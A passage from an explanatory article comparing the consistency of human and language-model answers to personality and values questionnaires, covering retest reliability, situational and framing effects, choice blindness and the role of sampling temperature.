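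Christopher Achen and other critics replied that bad questions could produce the same pattern. Suppose answers correlate at 0.4 over each two-year period and also over the full four years. Heise's method then gives a reliability of 0.4 × 0.4 ÷ 0.4 = 0.4, and a stability, corrected for measurement error, of 0.4 ÷ 0.4 = 1. On this reading, nobody's opinion changed, and the survey measured opinions poorly.

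In *The Strength of Issues* (2008), Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder tested the critics' explanation by averaging many questions on the same broad issue. In theory, the average of ten questions with a reliability of 0.4 each would have a reliability of 0.87 if they all measured the same thing. The averages were much more stable than the single answers, which is hard to explain if most people were answering at random.

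Converse could still be partly right. An average over ten economic questions measures a general leaning to the left or right, and someone can have a stable leaning without ever having formed an opinion about who should own power stations. The dispute continues. Jenke and King ask in the title of a 2026 working paper whether to blame "respondents with nonexistent preferences or researchers with flawed measures".

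The same ambiguity arises when a model's answers to single questions are unstable. Researchers would need to average its answers to many questions about the same value before concluding that they reflect no stable value.

### How often people repeat their own answers after two weeks

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, then asked them 177 core questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances. On the 150 questions that did not overlap with the interview, participants gave the same answer two weeks later 79.5% of the time.

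Park and colleagues needed this figure to judge how well a language model could predict each person's answers from the interview. A model can't reasonably be expected to get every answer right if people change about a fifth of their own answers within two weeks. The first version of the paper, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, therefore divided the model's accuracy by the participants' own consistency. This produced the widely quoted result of 85%, which still appears in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026). The revised paper uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and reports raw accuracy of 69.4% from interviews alone and 72.8% from interviews plus other survey answers. Dividing these by the participants' consistency of 79.5% would give 87% and 92%.

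The division makes the predictions look better than they are. Always guessing the most common answer in the sample is right 59.3% of the time, and dividing by 79.5% raises that score to 75%, even though the guesses use no information about the individual. On a scale from 59.3% to 79.5%, the model gets halfway with interviews alone and two thirds of the way with both sources.

People's own consistency is also not a strict upper limit on a model's accuracy. Someone who answers "yes" 70% of the time will give the same answer twice only 58% of the time, but a model that always predicts "yes" will be right 70% of the time. Dividing the model's accuracy by the person's consistency could therefore give a score above 100%.

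For the Big Five, Park and colleagues report a two-week correlation of 0.95, well above Gnambs's 0.816. They seem to have calculated it across the five traits within each person, whereas Gnambs's figure is for differences between people. Most people have broadly similar profiles, so a high correlation is easier to reach with the within-person measure. A model given only participants' demographics reached 0.73 on that measure, though its average error was no smaller than that from predicting the sample average for everyone.

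### Which human figure to use

The main results differ in what people answered, how long they waited and what the researchers counted:

| Source | What people answered | People | Interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A meta-analysis of dependability coefficients* | Big Five, trait scores | 14,923 | Up to 2 months | Correlation 0.82 |
| Henry and colleagues | HEXACO, trait scores | 416 | 13 days | Correlation 0.88 |
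| Henry and colleagues | HEXACO, single items | 416 | 13 days | Correlation 0.65 |
| Vecchione and colleagues | Ten values, ages 20 to 28 | 270 | 4 years | Correlations 0.69 and 0.77 |
| Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong | Single moral dilemmas | 288 | 6–8 days | Correlation 0.66; 14% reversed |
| Keswani and colleagues | Single kidney choices | 404 | Up to 2 weeks | 6–20% differ from usual choice |
| Park and colleagues | Single survey questions | 1,052 | 2 weeks | 79.5% identical |

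Single answers to moral dilemmas are about as stable (0.66) as single personality items (0.65). The higher figure for personality, 0.88, is for scores based on 16 items, so comparing it with 0.66 exaggerates how much less stable moral judgments are. Whether a questionnaire measures morality or personality still makes some difference, since most published figures for moral questionnaires are below Gnambs's median for the Big Five, but the number of items behind a score can matter more.

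Researchers who compare the consistency of a model's answers to single questions with people's should therefore use a human baseline that was also measured on single questions. Preferably, the baseline should come from people retested after about two weeks. An interval of several years would make it too lenient for a model that hasn't been altered between tests.

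## How much people change with the situation and the wording

In a retest study, people answer the same questions twice, usually in the same kind of setting. When psychologists change the setting, the wording or the order of the questions, people are much less consistent than the retest figures suggest, although many of the changes in their answers are predictable.

### Honest in one situation, dishonest in another

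In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May tested whether honesty, self-control and altruism are general traits. According to Croom's *Aristotelian Moral Psychology and the Situationist Challenge* (2015), they studied 10,865 children from 23 American communities, using 33 tests of behaviour in the classroom, at home, at play and in athletics. The average correlation between tests was only about 0.20. For example, knowing whether a child cheated on a test was almost no help in predicting whether the same child would steal money, according to Macmillan's *The Social–Cognitive Approach*.

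If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.20 means that a child who is more honest than average on one test has a 56% chance of being more honest than average on another, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated.

Theodore Newcomb got an even lower figure for extraversion in 1929. He collected daily records of 51 boys in 21 situations at a summer camp, including how much each boy talked at meals and how often he played alone. The average correlation across situations was about 0.14. Mischel (2004), in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*, recalls that the result shocked Newcomb and eventually led him to switch to social psychology.

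Walter Mischel had reviewed decades of such studies in his 1968 book *Personality and Assessment*. He claimed that the correlation between people's behaviour in one situation and in another rarely exceeds 0.30, or at most 0.40, and that personality scores predict behaviour no better. Many psychologists read the book as an attack on their whole field, and the "person-situation debate" that followed lasted for decades. Some philosophers later went further, and Croom quotes Gilbert Harman as saying that there is "no empirical basis for the existence of character traits".

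People disagree about whether a correlation of 0.40 is low. The personality psychologist David Funder points out in his textbook chapter *The Person-Situation Debate* (W. W. Norton) that it allows correct predictions 70% of the time, when chance would give 50%. That figure assumes that both measures have only two outcomes, each equally common. For bell-shaped scores split at the average, the figure would be 63%.

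Funder's better argument is that the effects of situations are no larger than those of personality. He and Daniel Ozer converted the results of famous social psychology experiments to correlations. In one experiment, people in a hurry were less likely to help someone in distress, and the correlation between hurrying and helping was −0.39. Moving the victim out of sight or the authority figure closer in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments had effects of about the same size. A later review of the field found that the typical effect of a situation was a correlation of 0.21. These experiments compared groups of people in different situations, whereas Hartshorne and May followed the same children from one situation to another. So a low correlation across situations doesn't mean that any one feature of the situation controls what people do.

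### Averaging many occasions

In 1979, Seymour Epstein replied to Mischel that one action is a poor measure of a person, just as one exam question is a poor measure of what a student knows. Averaged over many occasions, people's behaviour should show stable differences. The Spearman-Brown formula, used above for questionnaire items, gives the expected size of the improvement. If the correlation between single occasions is 0.2, two averages of 20 occasions each should correlate at:

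(20 × 0.2) ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.2) = 4 ÷ 4.8 ≈ 0.83

Suppose a person's behaviour on any occasion is the sum of a lasting tendency and effects specific to that occasion. If behaviour on one occasion correlates at 0.2 with behaviour on another, the lasting tendency accounts for 0.2 of the variance and the occasion-specific effects for 0.8. Averaging over 20 occasions leaves the tendency's variance at 0.2 but shrinks that of the occasion-specific effects to 0.8 ÷ 20 = 0.04. The tendency then accounts for 0.2 ÷ 0.24, or 83%, of the variance in the average.

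But a good measure of someone's average is still not a good guide to what they will do next:

| Occasions averaged | Correlation with another average of the same size | Correlation with one new occasion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.41 |

Even a perfect measure of the average would correlate at only 0.45 with a single new occasion. Mischel's ceiling of about 0.40 and Epstein's stable averages could therefore both come from the same data.

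The formula assumes that the occasions are about equally related to one another. If all 20 tests take place in a classroom, their average may be an excellent measure of classroom honesty but a poor measure of honesty at home.

Croom argues that Hartshorne and May's own data support Epstein, because correlations rose to between 0.50 and 0.60 when they combined several tests. His main example, a figure of 0.61 for altruism, is the correlation between children's total test scores and their reputation for helpfulness, so it doesn't show how well one set of tests predicts another. It does suggest that the people around these children could tell which of them were more helpful overall. Croom adds that children may be less consistent than adults, which would make the study a poor guide to people in general.

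### Variable from hour to hour, stable from week to week

In *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (2004), Fleeson measured both kinds of consistency in the same people. Several times a day for a few weeks, participants used handheld computers to rate, from 1 to 7, how extraverted, agreeable, conscientious, emotionally stable and intellectual their current behaviour was. This gave each person a distribution of scores on each trait.

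The typical person's behaviour varied more from one occasion to the next than average behaviour varied between people, and about as much as their mood did. Yet each person's average for one week was nearly the same as their average for another, with correlations typically around 0.9.

The Spearman-Brown formula shows how both results can be true. Someone who makes five reports a day makes 35 in a week, and averaging 35 occasions would raise a single-occasion correlation of 0.2 to 0.90. A stable average could also partly reflect a stable routine, since most people go to the same job and come home to the same family every week. Comparing weeks spent in very different surroundings, such as one at work and one on a walking holiday, would be a harder test of stability.

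Fleeson concluded that both sides of the debate had been right, one about how people behave at a given moment and the other about how they tend to behave over time. Some disagreement remains over how to describe the first. Funder writes that the most talkative person at a party will probably also be the most talkative in a queue at a government office, while Fleeson writes that the most talkative people at a party are not likely to be the most talkative in a seminar. If talkativeness in the two settings has a correlation of 0.4 or less, Fleeson is right for any sizeable group, though the most talkative person at the party would still usually talk more than average in the seminar.

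These results help explain why people's scores correlate at about 0.8 when they retake a personality questionnaire, while their behavior correlates at only 0.2 between two situations. An item such as "Is outgoing, sociable" mentions no particular occasion, so respondents probably do some of the averaging themselves. A questionnaire score is therefore closer to Fleeson's weekly average than to a single act. Researchers who compare a model's choices in two scenarios need the lower human baseline, and those who average its choices over many scenarios need the higher one.

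### If this situation, then that behaviour

Mischel never accepted averaging people's behavior across situations as a complete answer. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, compare it to describing the weather only by its long-run averages. The averages are accurate and useful for showing that San Francisco is cooler than Los Angeles, but a meteorologist who studied only averages would not learn to predict a storm.

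Mischel gives the example of two people who are equally aggressive on average. One is aggressive towards people he has power over and friendly to those who have power over him, while the other does the reverse. Anyone who works with them would want to know which is which, but couldn't tell from their averages.

To find out whether real people have such patterns, Yuichi Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright observed children aged 7 to 13 for an average of 167 hours each over six weeks at a residential summer camp. They recorded how each child behaved in five situations: when another child teased or provoked them or approached them in a friendly way, and when an adult praised them, warned them or punished them with time out.

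Nearly everyone is more aggressive when teased than when praised, so the researchers first removed this shared pattern by measuring each child's behaviour in standard deviations above or below the average for each situation. One child was more than two standard deviations above average in verbal aggression when an adult warned him, but below average when another child approached him in a friendly way. A second child was most aggressive, relative to the other children, when approached in a friendly way.

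The researchers then calculated each child's profile twice, from separate sets of occasions, and correlated the two. If the remaining differences were only noise, the correlations should have averaged about zero. They averaged 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for prosocial talk. When the researchers used only the three unpleasant situations, the correlation for verbal aggression was still 0.48, so the profiles reflected more than a difference between how children react to pleasant and unpleasant treatment.

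These within-person correlations are moderate. Chance can easily distort a profile of five points, and the correlation in the example was 0.89 for the first child but 0.49 for the second. The camp was for children with behaviour problems, particularly aggression, whose patterns may have been unusually marked. Even so, the average correlations are clearly above zero for all four behaviours, which is hard to explain if a person's behaviour is just their average plus random variation.

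A study of 63 college students suggests that such patterns also matter to how people see themselves. Students who considered themselves consistently conscientious were no more consistent from one situation to another than students who didn't. But their profiles across situations were more stable, with an average correlation near 0.5, compared with close to zero for the other students. When people call themselves consistent, they may mean that they reliably do the same thing in the same kind of situation.

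### Lives saved and lives lost

Details that seem morally unimportant can also affect how people behave. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so. Critics have challenged whether such experiments are valid. The evidence that wording affects people's choices is much stronger.

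The best-known example is the disease problem, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981 in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They told participants that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and asked them to choose between two programmes. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, and the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option.

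A second group read descriptions of the same two programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

Each person saw only one version, so the experiment didn't show any individual giving inconsistent answers. But if the two groups were alike, the results limit how many people would have answered the two versions differently. At least 50% would have chosen the certain option in one version and the gamble in the other, since fewer could not produce a gap of 50 percentage points. The figure could be as high as 94% if some people would also have switched in the opposite direction. Asking each person both questions would narrow this range, but people might notice the similarity and match their answers on purpose.

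Some people may also understand the two versions differently. They could take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be saved, and "400 people will die" to mean that at least 400 will die. The certain option would then be better in the first version than in the second, so switching choices would be reasonable.

The framing effect in the disease problem is unusually large. *Valence Framing Effects on Moral Judgments* (McDonald et al., 2021) combined 146 experiments that described the same moral choice in positive or negative terms. When separate groups read the two versions, the average effect was a Cohen's d of 0.50, or 0.22 after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish striking results more readily than null ones.

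With the uncorrected effect of framing on moral judgment (d = 0.50), a randomly chosen person from the group whose wording encourages higher ratings will give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the other group 64% of the time. With the corrected effect (d = 0.22), this falls to 56%. As correlations, these effects are about 0.24 and 0.11, compared with about 0.50 for the disease problem. The typical effect of a situation is 0.21, which is slightly smaller than the uncorrected framing effect and about twice the corrected one.

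Because these values of d use the spread between people, they are not comparable with the 5.86 that Kovač and colleagues reported for GPT-3.5.

### Philosophers and the order of questions

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested whether people who think about moral dilemmas for a living are harder to sway. They gave pairs of scenarios to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. In one pair, a person can save five people from a runaway railway vehicle, in one scenario by pushing someone into its path and in the other by flipping a switch that diverts it towards someone else. Some participants read about the push first and others about the switch.

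The order affected the judgments of all three groups by similar amounts. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, such as whether using someone's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect. In a follow-up published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and encouraged them to consider other ways of describing the case. This didn't reduce the effect, and philosophers who claimed expertise on these issues were no more resistant to it. The framing of a version of the disease problem also affected the philosophers' judgments.

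Each participant judged both scenarios, but the order effect is a difference between groups who read them in different orders. It may arise partly because people try to be consistent. Most people find pushing worse than flipping the switch. Someone who has just condemned the push may feel obliged to judge the switch more harshly too, and participants did tend to judge the two cases more alike when the push came first. Trying to give matching answers within one questionnaire can therefore make people's answers depend more on the order of the questions.

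### Defending the opposite answer

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a magic trick to test individuals directly. They asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a scale from 1 to 9. Some participants rated general principles, and others rated statements about current controversies, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor e-mail to fight crime and terrorism.

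The sheet of statements included a lightly glued slip of paper. When participants folded the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to the clipboard and exposed new wording underneath. Someone who had agreed that surveillance should be forbidden now saw the same rating next to a statement that it should be permitted. The researchers asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which the new wording had reversed.

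Participants corrected only 47% of the reversed answers, even counting those who said afterwards that something had seemed wrong. Most participants (69%) accepted at least one reversed answer, and 53% argued at least once for the opposite of their original view, clearly enough that three independent raters who didn't know the original answer all agreed on which side they were defending.

The reversals that participants missed were large, averaging 4.4 points. People with extreme ratings noticed reversals more often but still missed about a third. Those who said their moral opinions were generally strong did no better than others. Politically active participants were more likely to catch reversals on current controversies than on general principles.

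In the retest study of moral dilemmas, by contrast, only 14% of ratings crossed the middle of the scale after a week. The two studies used different questions and different tasks. Hall and colleagues' participants were looking at a sheet that appeared to record, in their own handwriting, the answers they had given a few minutes earlier, and most people have no reason to doubt such a sheet. Some may also have been embarrassed to admit a mistake, although the researchers tried to make corrections easy. The experiment is therefore much better evidence of how readily people will defend a view they believe is theirs than of how often they would change it unprompted.

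The same effect, called choice blindness, occurs outside moral questions. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first study of it. Participants picked the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers sometimes handed them the other one and asked them to explain their choice. Participants missed 87% of the swaps at the time. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that researchers have since replicated choice blindness in various domains, and that people can come to like the option they rejected more than they did before.

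Hall and colleagues are reluctant to conclude that their participants had no real attitudes, because that would mean about half of the Swedish population had no attitudes on the most prominent moral issues of the day. They also resist blaming the questionnaire, which was much like those other researchers use.

### Predictable changes

People's answers in these studies often change in systematic ways. More people gamble when a question mentions deaths than when it mentions rescues. Even in the choice-blindness survey, people whose reversed ratings were more extreme tended to argue more strongly for the reversed view. The correlation between those ratings and raters' estimates of how strongly people argued was 0.71.

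Ordinary measures of consistency can miss this kind of pattern. Suppose one person scores 6 out of 7 for honesty with friends and 2 with customers, and gets the same scores a month later. Another person scores 6 and 2 the first time but 2 and 6 the second. Both average 4 each time, with a 4-point difference between situations, but the first has a stable pattern and the second may have none. A researcher who measured each situation only once could not tell them apart.

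In *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026) instructed models to have a certain personality. They also ask whether differences between the models' behaviour in small talk and in negotiation are inconsistency or a human-like adaptation to the setting. Repeating each setting would show whether the differences are stable, but not whether they are distinctive, because a model might be doing what almost anyone would do in a negotiation. Mischel and Shoda's method addresses this by first subtracting the average response to each situation. Applying it to models would require a group of other models or people to supply the average, and at least two separate samples of behaviour from each situation.

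## Giving a model the same questionnaire again

Psychologists who retest people usually wait a week or more so that participants forget some of their earlier answers. A language model has no access to its earlier answers in a new conversation. Unless its provider has changed it, its weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its output) are the same on both runs. It therefore gives each answer the same probability, and two runs a second apart are as good a retest as two runs a month apart. The runs differ essentially only in the random draw that turns the probabilities into an answer.

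Giving a model the same questionnaire again is like asking someone a question, erasing their memory of it, and asking again a moment later while they are in the same mood. The retest measures only how much the model's answers vary from one run to the next. It can't detect lasting change, because the model hasn't changed between runs.

### Temperature, seeds and silent updates

The result also depends on a setting that people don't have. A temperature of T changes the probability p of each option to:

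new probability = p^(1/T) ÷ (sum of p^(1/T) over all the options)

Take a model that leans 70 to 30 towards "yes" on a yes/no question:

| Temperature | Chance of "yes" | Chance that two answers match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 74% |
| 0.2 | 99% | 97% |
| 0 (greedy decoding) | 100% | 100% |

The weights are the same in every row. A researcher could make almost any model look steadier than people by turning the temperature down.

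A low temperature does much less to make answers consistent when two options are nearly tied. At 0.2, a 51 to 49 split becomes only 55 to 45. This may be why Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, still found plenty of variation at that temperature. They asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, both from 2024, to predict which emoji belonged to a social media post. On more than half of the posts, the answer varied across five runs, although both models were highly consistent on mathematics problems.

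Researchers can't always choose the temperature. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) requested 0.7, but Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports the setting, and they ran the GPT-5 models at their default. They also gave every repeat a new random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random draws. With the same seed and prompt, a program may replay its first answer, which would look like perfect reliability.

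Lin warns about silent model updates. To help others detect them, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė logged the version that the provider reported with each response, but they didn't correct their main results for possible updates. They dropped four models from a later condition because the services hosting the models had retired them or kept limiting access.

### Sixty people and four models

*A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few studies to retest both people and models. Its human participants were 60 people aged 18 to 30, recruited at Tianjin University, half of them introverts and half extroverts. Each participant filled in seven questionnaires in one day and the same seven two weeks later. Four were a Chinese version of the Big Five Inventory (BFI-2) and three rewordings of it. The other three were the Myers-Briggs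 Type Indicator (MBTI), a popular test that makes people choose between two options, and two rewordings of it. The correlations between the two occasions ranged from 0.716 to 0.931.

The researchers then gave the questionnaires 100 times each to GPT-4o, DeepSeek, Llama 3.1 8B and ChatGLM3-6B, which date from 2023 to early 2025. They reported the mean and variance of each model's scores but didn't calculate correlations for the models. Each Big Five trait has 12 items, so scores run from 12 to 60. GPT-4o averaged 55.1 for conscientiousness with a variance of 1.4, which is a standard deviation (SD) of about 1.2 points. The largest variance was 14.6, an SD of 3.8 points, for Llama's neuroticism score on one of the rewordings.

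Wang and colleagues conclude that models are much less stable than people. They say that the variance for each individual person "approached zero", but their correlations make this hard to believe. The correlation for agreeableness was 0.764, which means that about 24% of the variance in people's scores came from differences between a person's two results. That amount of variance could be close to zero only if all the participants had nearly identical scores.

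A correlation of 0.8 and a variance of 5 can't be compared directly. But the published means and variances are enough to calculate an intraclass correlation (ICC) for the models, by treating the four of them as four respondents:

| Trait (original BFI-2) | People, two-week correlation | Four models, ICC between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Agreeableness | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.84 | 0.96 |
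| Neuroticism | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Openness | 0.86 | 0.87 |

By this measure, the models are more reliable than people on three traits, about equal on one and less reliable on one. But the sample is only four models, and the large differences between them raise the ICC. On agreeableness, for example, GPT-4o and DeepSeek averaged over 57, while the two small models averaged about 40.

Another check avoids this problem by comparing how far scores move in points. The variance within a typical person is:

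variance within a person = SD² × (1 − r)

Here SD is the spread of scores across people, and r is the retest correlation. The study doesn't report this spread. If it was 7 points, or a little under 0.6 points per item, the variance within a person would range from 4.8 for neuroticism to 11.6 for agreeableness. GPT-4o's variance is below the human figure on all five traits, DeepSeek's and ChatGLM's on four, and Llama's on only one.

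If people's scores were less spread out, people would look steadier, but the SD on conscientiousness would have to be only about 3 points, or a quarter of a point per item, for them to match GPT-4o. On simple repetition, the data therefore probably support the study's conclusion that people are steadier than Llama, but support the opposite conclusion for GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues' claim that the two large models were steadier than the two small ones is better supported, because it compares variances with variances.

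They also say that they fixed the random seeds. Since the scores still varied, the seeds can't have fixed the draws.

### The reworded versions and the role-play

The second part of the study compares the original questionnaires with the rewordings. For the item "I am a talkative and sociable person", one rewording asks how similar the respondent is to someone who is talkative and sociable. Another asks whether "you are talkative and sociable" is an accurate description. The third leaves a blank in the sentence for a word from "never" to "always".

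People's scores on the four versions of the BFI-2 agreed closely, with ICCs from 0.88 to 0.93. For the models, Wang and colleagues compared average scores and found some large shifts. Llama's conscientiousness score was 10.3 points higher on the fill-in-the-blank version than on the original, while GPT-4o's was 6.4 points lower. ChatGLM's extraversion score fell by 7 points on the version about accurate descriptions, partly because it refused to answer some items.

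These are again different statistics. The researchers used a form of the ICC that isn't affected by shifts shared by the whole group. Such a shift is quite possible on the fill-in-the-blank version, since "often" doesn't mean the same as "agree".

When that form of the ICC is calculated for single runs of the four models, the results are more mixed than for simple repetition. The models match people on agreeableness (0.89 against 0.88) and neuroticism (0.91 for both). They score lower on conscientiousness (0.82 against 0.92), openness (0.81 against 0.93) and especially extraversion (0.67 against 0.92). So the claim that rewording affects models more than people is better supported than the claim about repetition. But the participants answered all the versions on the same day and could remember what they had said, which gave them an advantage over the models.

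In the third part, Wang and colleagues had people and models answer as four characters: a very introverted person, a very extroverted person, the reserved Lin Daiyu from a classic Chinese novel, and Sun Wukong, the boisterous Monkey King. They wanted to know whether the respondents' own personalities showed through. Introverts and extroverts playing the same character did not differ significantly on the BFI-2, but they did on the MBTI for most of the characters. The researchers conclude that people can't completely leave their own personality behind.

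Their second piece of evidence is weaker. They measured how far each participant moved from their own normal score, and found that introverts and extroverts moved by different amounts. But they compared introverts playing Lin Daiyu with extroverts playing Sun Wukong, and introverts playing a very extroverted person with extroverts playing a very introverted one. The two groups had different normal scores and were playing different characters, so the distances could have differed even if everyone had played each character identically.

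For the models, the researchers compared GPT-4o with DeepSeek. Without a role, their average extraversion scores were 40.3 and 46.4. As Lin Daiyu they scored 23.7 and 25.8, as Sun Wukong 56.2 and 59.4, and as a very introverted person 18.7 and 17.4. The gap of 6.1 points between them shrank to between 1.3 and 3.3. Among people, the gaps between introverts and extroverts playing the same character on the original BFI-2 were between 0.5 and 2.8 points. Both sets of figures suggest that the role mattered far more than the starting point. They don't support a contrast between people who keep their personality and models that lose it. (The study describes ten runs per role, but its averages and test statistics fit 49 scores per model.)

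### Simulated employees

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested much newer models, a selection they finalized in June 2026. They used data from 263 Lithuanian employees who had answered 68 questions about their work performance, engagement at work and attitudes to change. They gave each model a real employee's profile, including gender, age, education, managerial role and sector, and told it to answer as that person. For the retest, they used 30 profiles and ran each one 20 times.

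The ICC ranged from 0.52 for DeepSeek 3.2 to 0.93 for GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen 3.7 Plus, with a median of 0.87. Of the 31 models with repeated runs, 23 scored at least 0.78, a figure for people that Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė took from published research. They conclude that most models are at least as reliable as a real person who takes the survey again. Small size may explain some of the exceptions, such as GPT-5.4 nano (0.56) and GPT-5.4 mini (0.67), but not Qwen 3.5 397B, a large model that scored 0.60.

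An ICC depends on lasting differences between respondents, and here the researchers created those differences by writing the profiles. When they changed only whether a profile described a manager, the answers moved by an average of 0.49 human SDs. Changing the gender moved them by only 0.06. An ICC of 0.93 therefore means that the model reliably gives different answers for different profiles, which it could do without having any steady attitudes to work of its own.

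The ICC may understate how steady these simulated employees are, because they differ from one another less than real employees do. On a typical question about work performance, the median model's spread between respondents was 0.55 times the human spread. Suppose the same ratio holds for whole scales, and set the human SD to 1. An ICC of 0.78 implies that a person's score varies between repeats with an SD of √(1 − 0.78) ≈ 0.47. For a model with an ICC of 0.87, that SD would be only 0.55 × √(1 − 0.87) ≈ 0.20.

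This and the Tianjin figures for GPT-4o make it likely that most recent large models repeat their questionnaire answers more closely than people do. The eight recent models that Lopez-Sola and colleagues tested without assigned profiles fit this pattern, but GPT-5.1 does not, because its value sorts were inconsistent.

### New versions of a model

A person who retakes a questionnaire years later may have grown up, changed jobs or had children in the meantime. Nothing comparable happens to a model between runs if its weights stay the same. A closer comparison would be to give the same questionnaire to successive versions of a model, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. The new version has been through training that the old one hasn't, which could have changed its answers in a lasting way.

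Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė scored how closely each model's simulated employees resembled the real ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Opus fell from 0.79 in version 4.7 to 0.74 in version 4.8, and the Chinese model GLM fell from 0.71 in version 5.1 to 0.64 in version 5.2. These drops suggest that a minor update can noticeably change how a model fills in a questionnaire, though an overall score doesn't show which answers changed.

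They also used the score to compare models with each other. Pairs from the same company averaged 0.77 and pairs from different companies 0.73. People usually resemble their earlier selves much more than they resemble strangers, so one might expect a larger difference if successive versions of a model were like one person at different ages. But the same-company pairs also include large models matched with small ones, which are more like siblings.

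A proper test would give each version of a model the questionnaire many times and correlate its ranking of values with the next version's, much as Vecchione and colleagues correlated young adults' rankings over four and eight years. It would also need to account for how similar unrelated models' rankings are, just as studies of people need to account for how similar strangers' rankings are.

### Perfect repetition

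If a model at temperature 1 answers each of 40 questions the same way in all ten runs, its chance of giving a different answer is probably below 1% on average. So the model isn't choosing at random, and its answers are predictable, at least for anyone who uses exactly the same prompt.

At temperature 0, getting the same answer every time doesn't show that a model strongly favors it. If the model chooses between two answers, it will repeat the more probable one whether its probability is 51% or 99%.

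A model can also be consistently wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' emoji task, the models gave their most frequent answer more often than the correct one, by 53 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3 and 39 for GPT-4o. A question about values has no answer key, so researchers can't check for this kind of error in the same way.

Du, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, asked four small models each item of Schwartz's 40-item values questionnaire ten times. The ten answers were not all the same on 100% of items for GLM4-9B, 77.5% for Llama 3 8B, 52.5% for Qwen2.5 7B and 0% for Mistral 7B. This measure is strict, because a model that gives its most common answer 95% of the time would still vary on about 40% of items (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The number of options probably also matters. GLM4-9B varied on every item of the questionnaire, which has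 six options, but never changed its answer when it had to choose between two actions in a described situation.

Mistral's answers were perfectly consistent when the questionnaire was repeated unchanged, but it kept only 20.5% of them when Du and colleagues paraphrased the items, added spelling mistakes or changed how the options were presented. Picking at random from six options would have kept about 17%.

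## Rewording questions and rearranging answers

Mistral 7B changed most of its answers after small changes to the prompt, but people might also change some answers if a questionnaire were reworded. To find out whether models change more, researchers have to give people both versions too, which they have rarely done. Human data exist for reworded questions and for different questions on the same topic. For reversed answer options, typing errors and reordered questions, researchers have either assumed how people would respond or made no comparison.

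### Paraphrases and related questions

For their 2024 study, Moore and colleagues had GPT-4 write about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, from abortion in the United States to pandas in China. Roughly half were translations, and most questions came in about five wordings. Two of the researchers read the English versions and found that only three of the 657 on controversial topics changed the question's meaning. One asked whether offering a route to citizenship is the government's responsibility, instead of whether the government should provide one.

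People answered only the questions about controversial American topics. One group of 81 answered a question and all its paraphrases, and another group of 84 answered several related questions about one topic.

The large models were at least as consistent as people across paraphrases. This is a little surprising, because the participants could see that they were answering nearly the same question repeatedly. But they may not have been paying close attention. They were online workers who typically finished in two and a half minutes, and the researchers had already dropped 30 of the original 195 for failing attention checks. The scoring also favoured the models, since it used the models' probabilities but only yes/no answers from people.

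The choice of models matters too. Moore and colleagues left out most small models because these models couldn't answer multiple-choice questions properly, and some of the small models they tried tended to pick an option because of its position. The models in the main comparison had therefore already passed a basic test of consistency.

The scores for related questions on one topic were as follows, where 0 means no inconsistency and about 0.46 is a complete flip:

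| | Average | Most consistent topic | Least consistent topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.29 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3, chat version | 0.19 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3, base version | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 |

The chat version of Llama 3 scored about 0.4 on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights, and people showed a similar contrast. The questions themselves explain much of this, so it doesn't necessarily mean that people and chat models are torn about the same issues. Three of the five euthanasia questions ask whether it is morally acceptable, whether it should be legal, and whether people have a right to decide how they die. The other two ask whether legal euthanasia could be misused and whether it could lead to involuntary euthanasia. Someone can coherently support legalisation and admit both risks, but the scoring counts those answers as three for euthanasia and two against, which gives about 0.45,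 almost the maximum.

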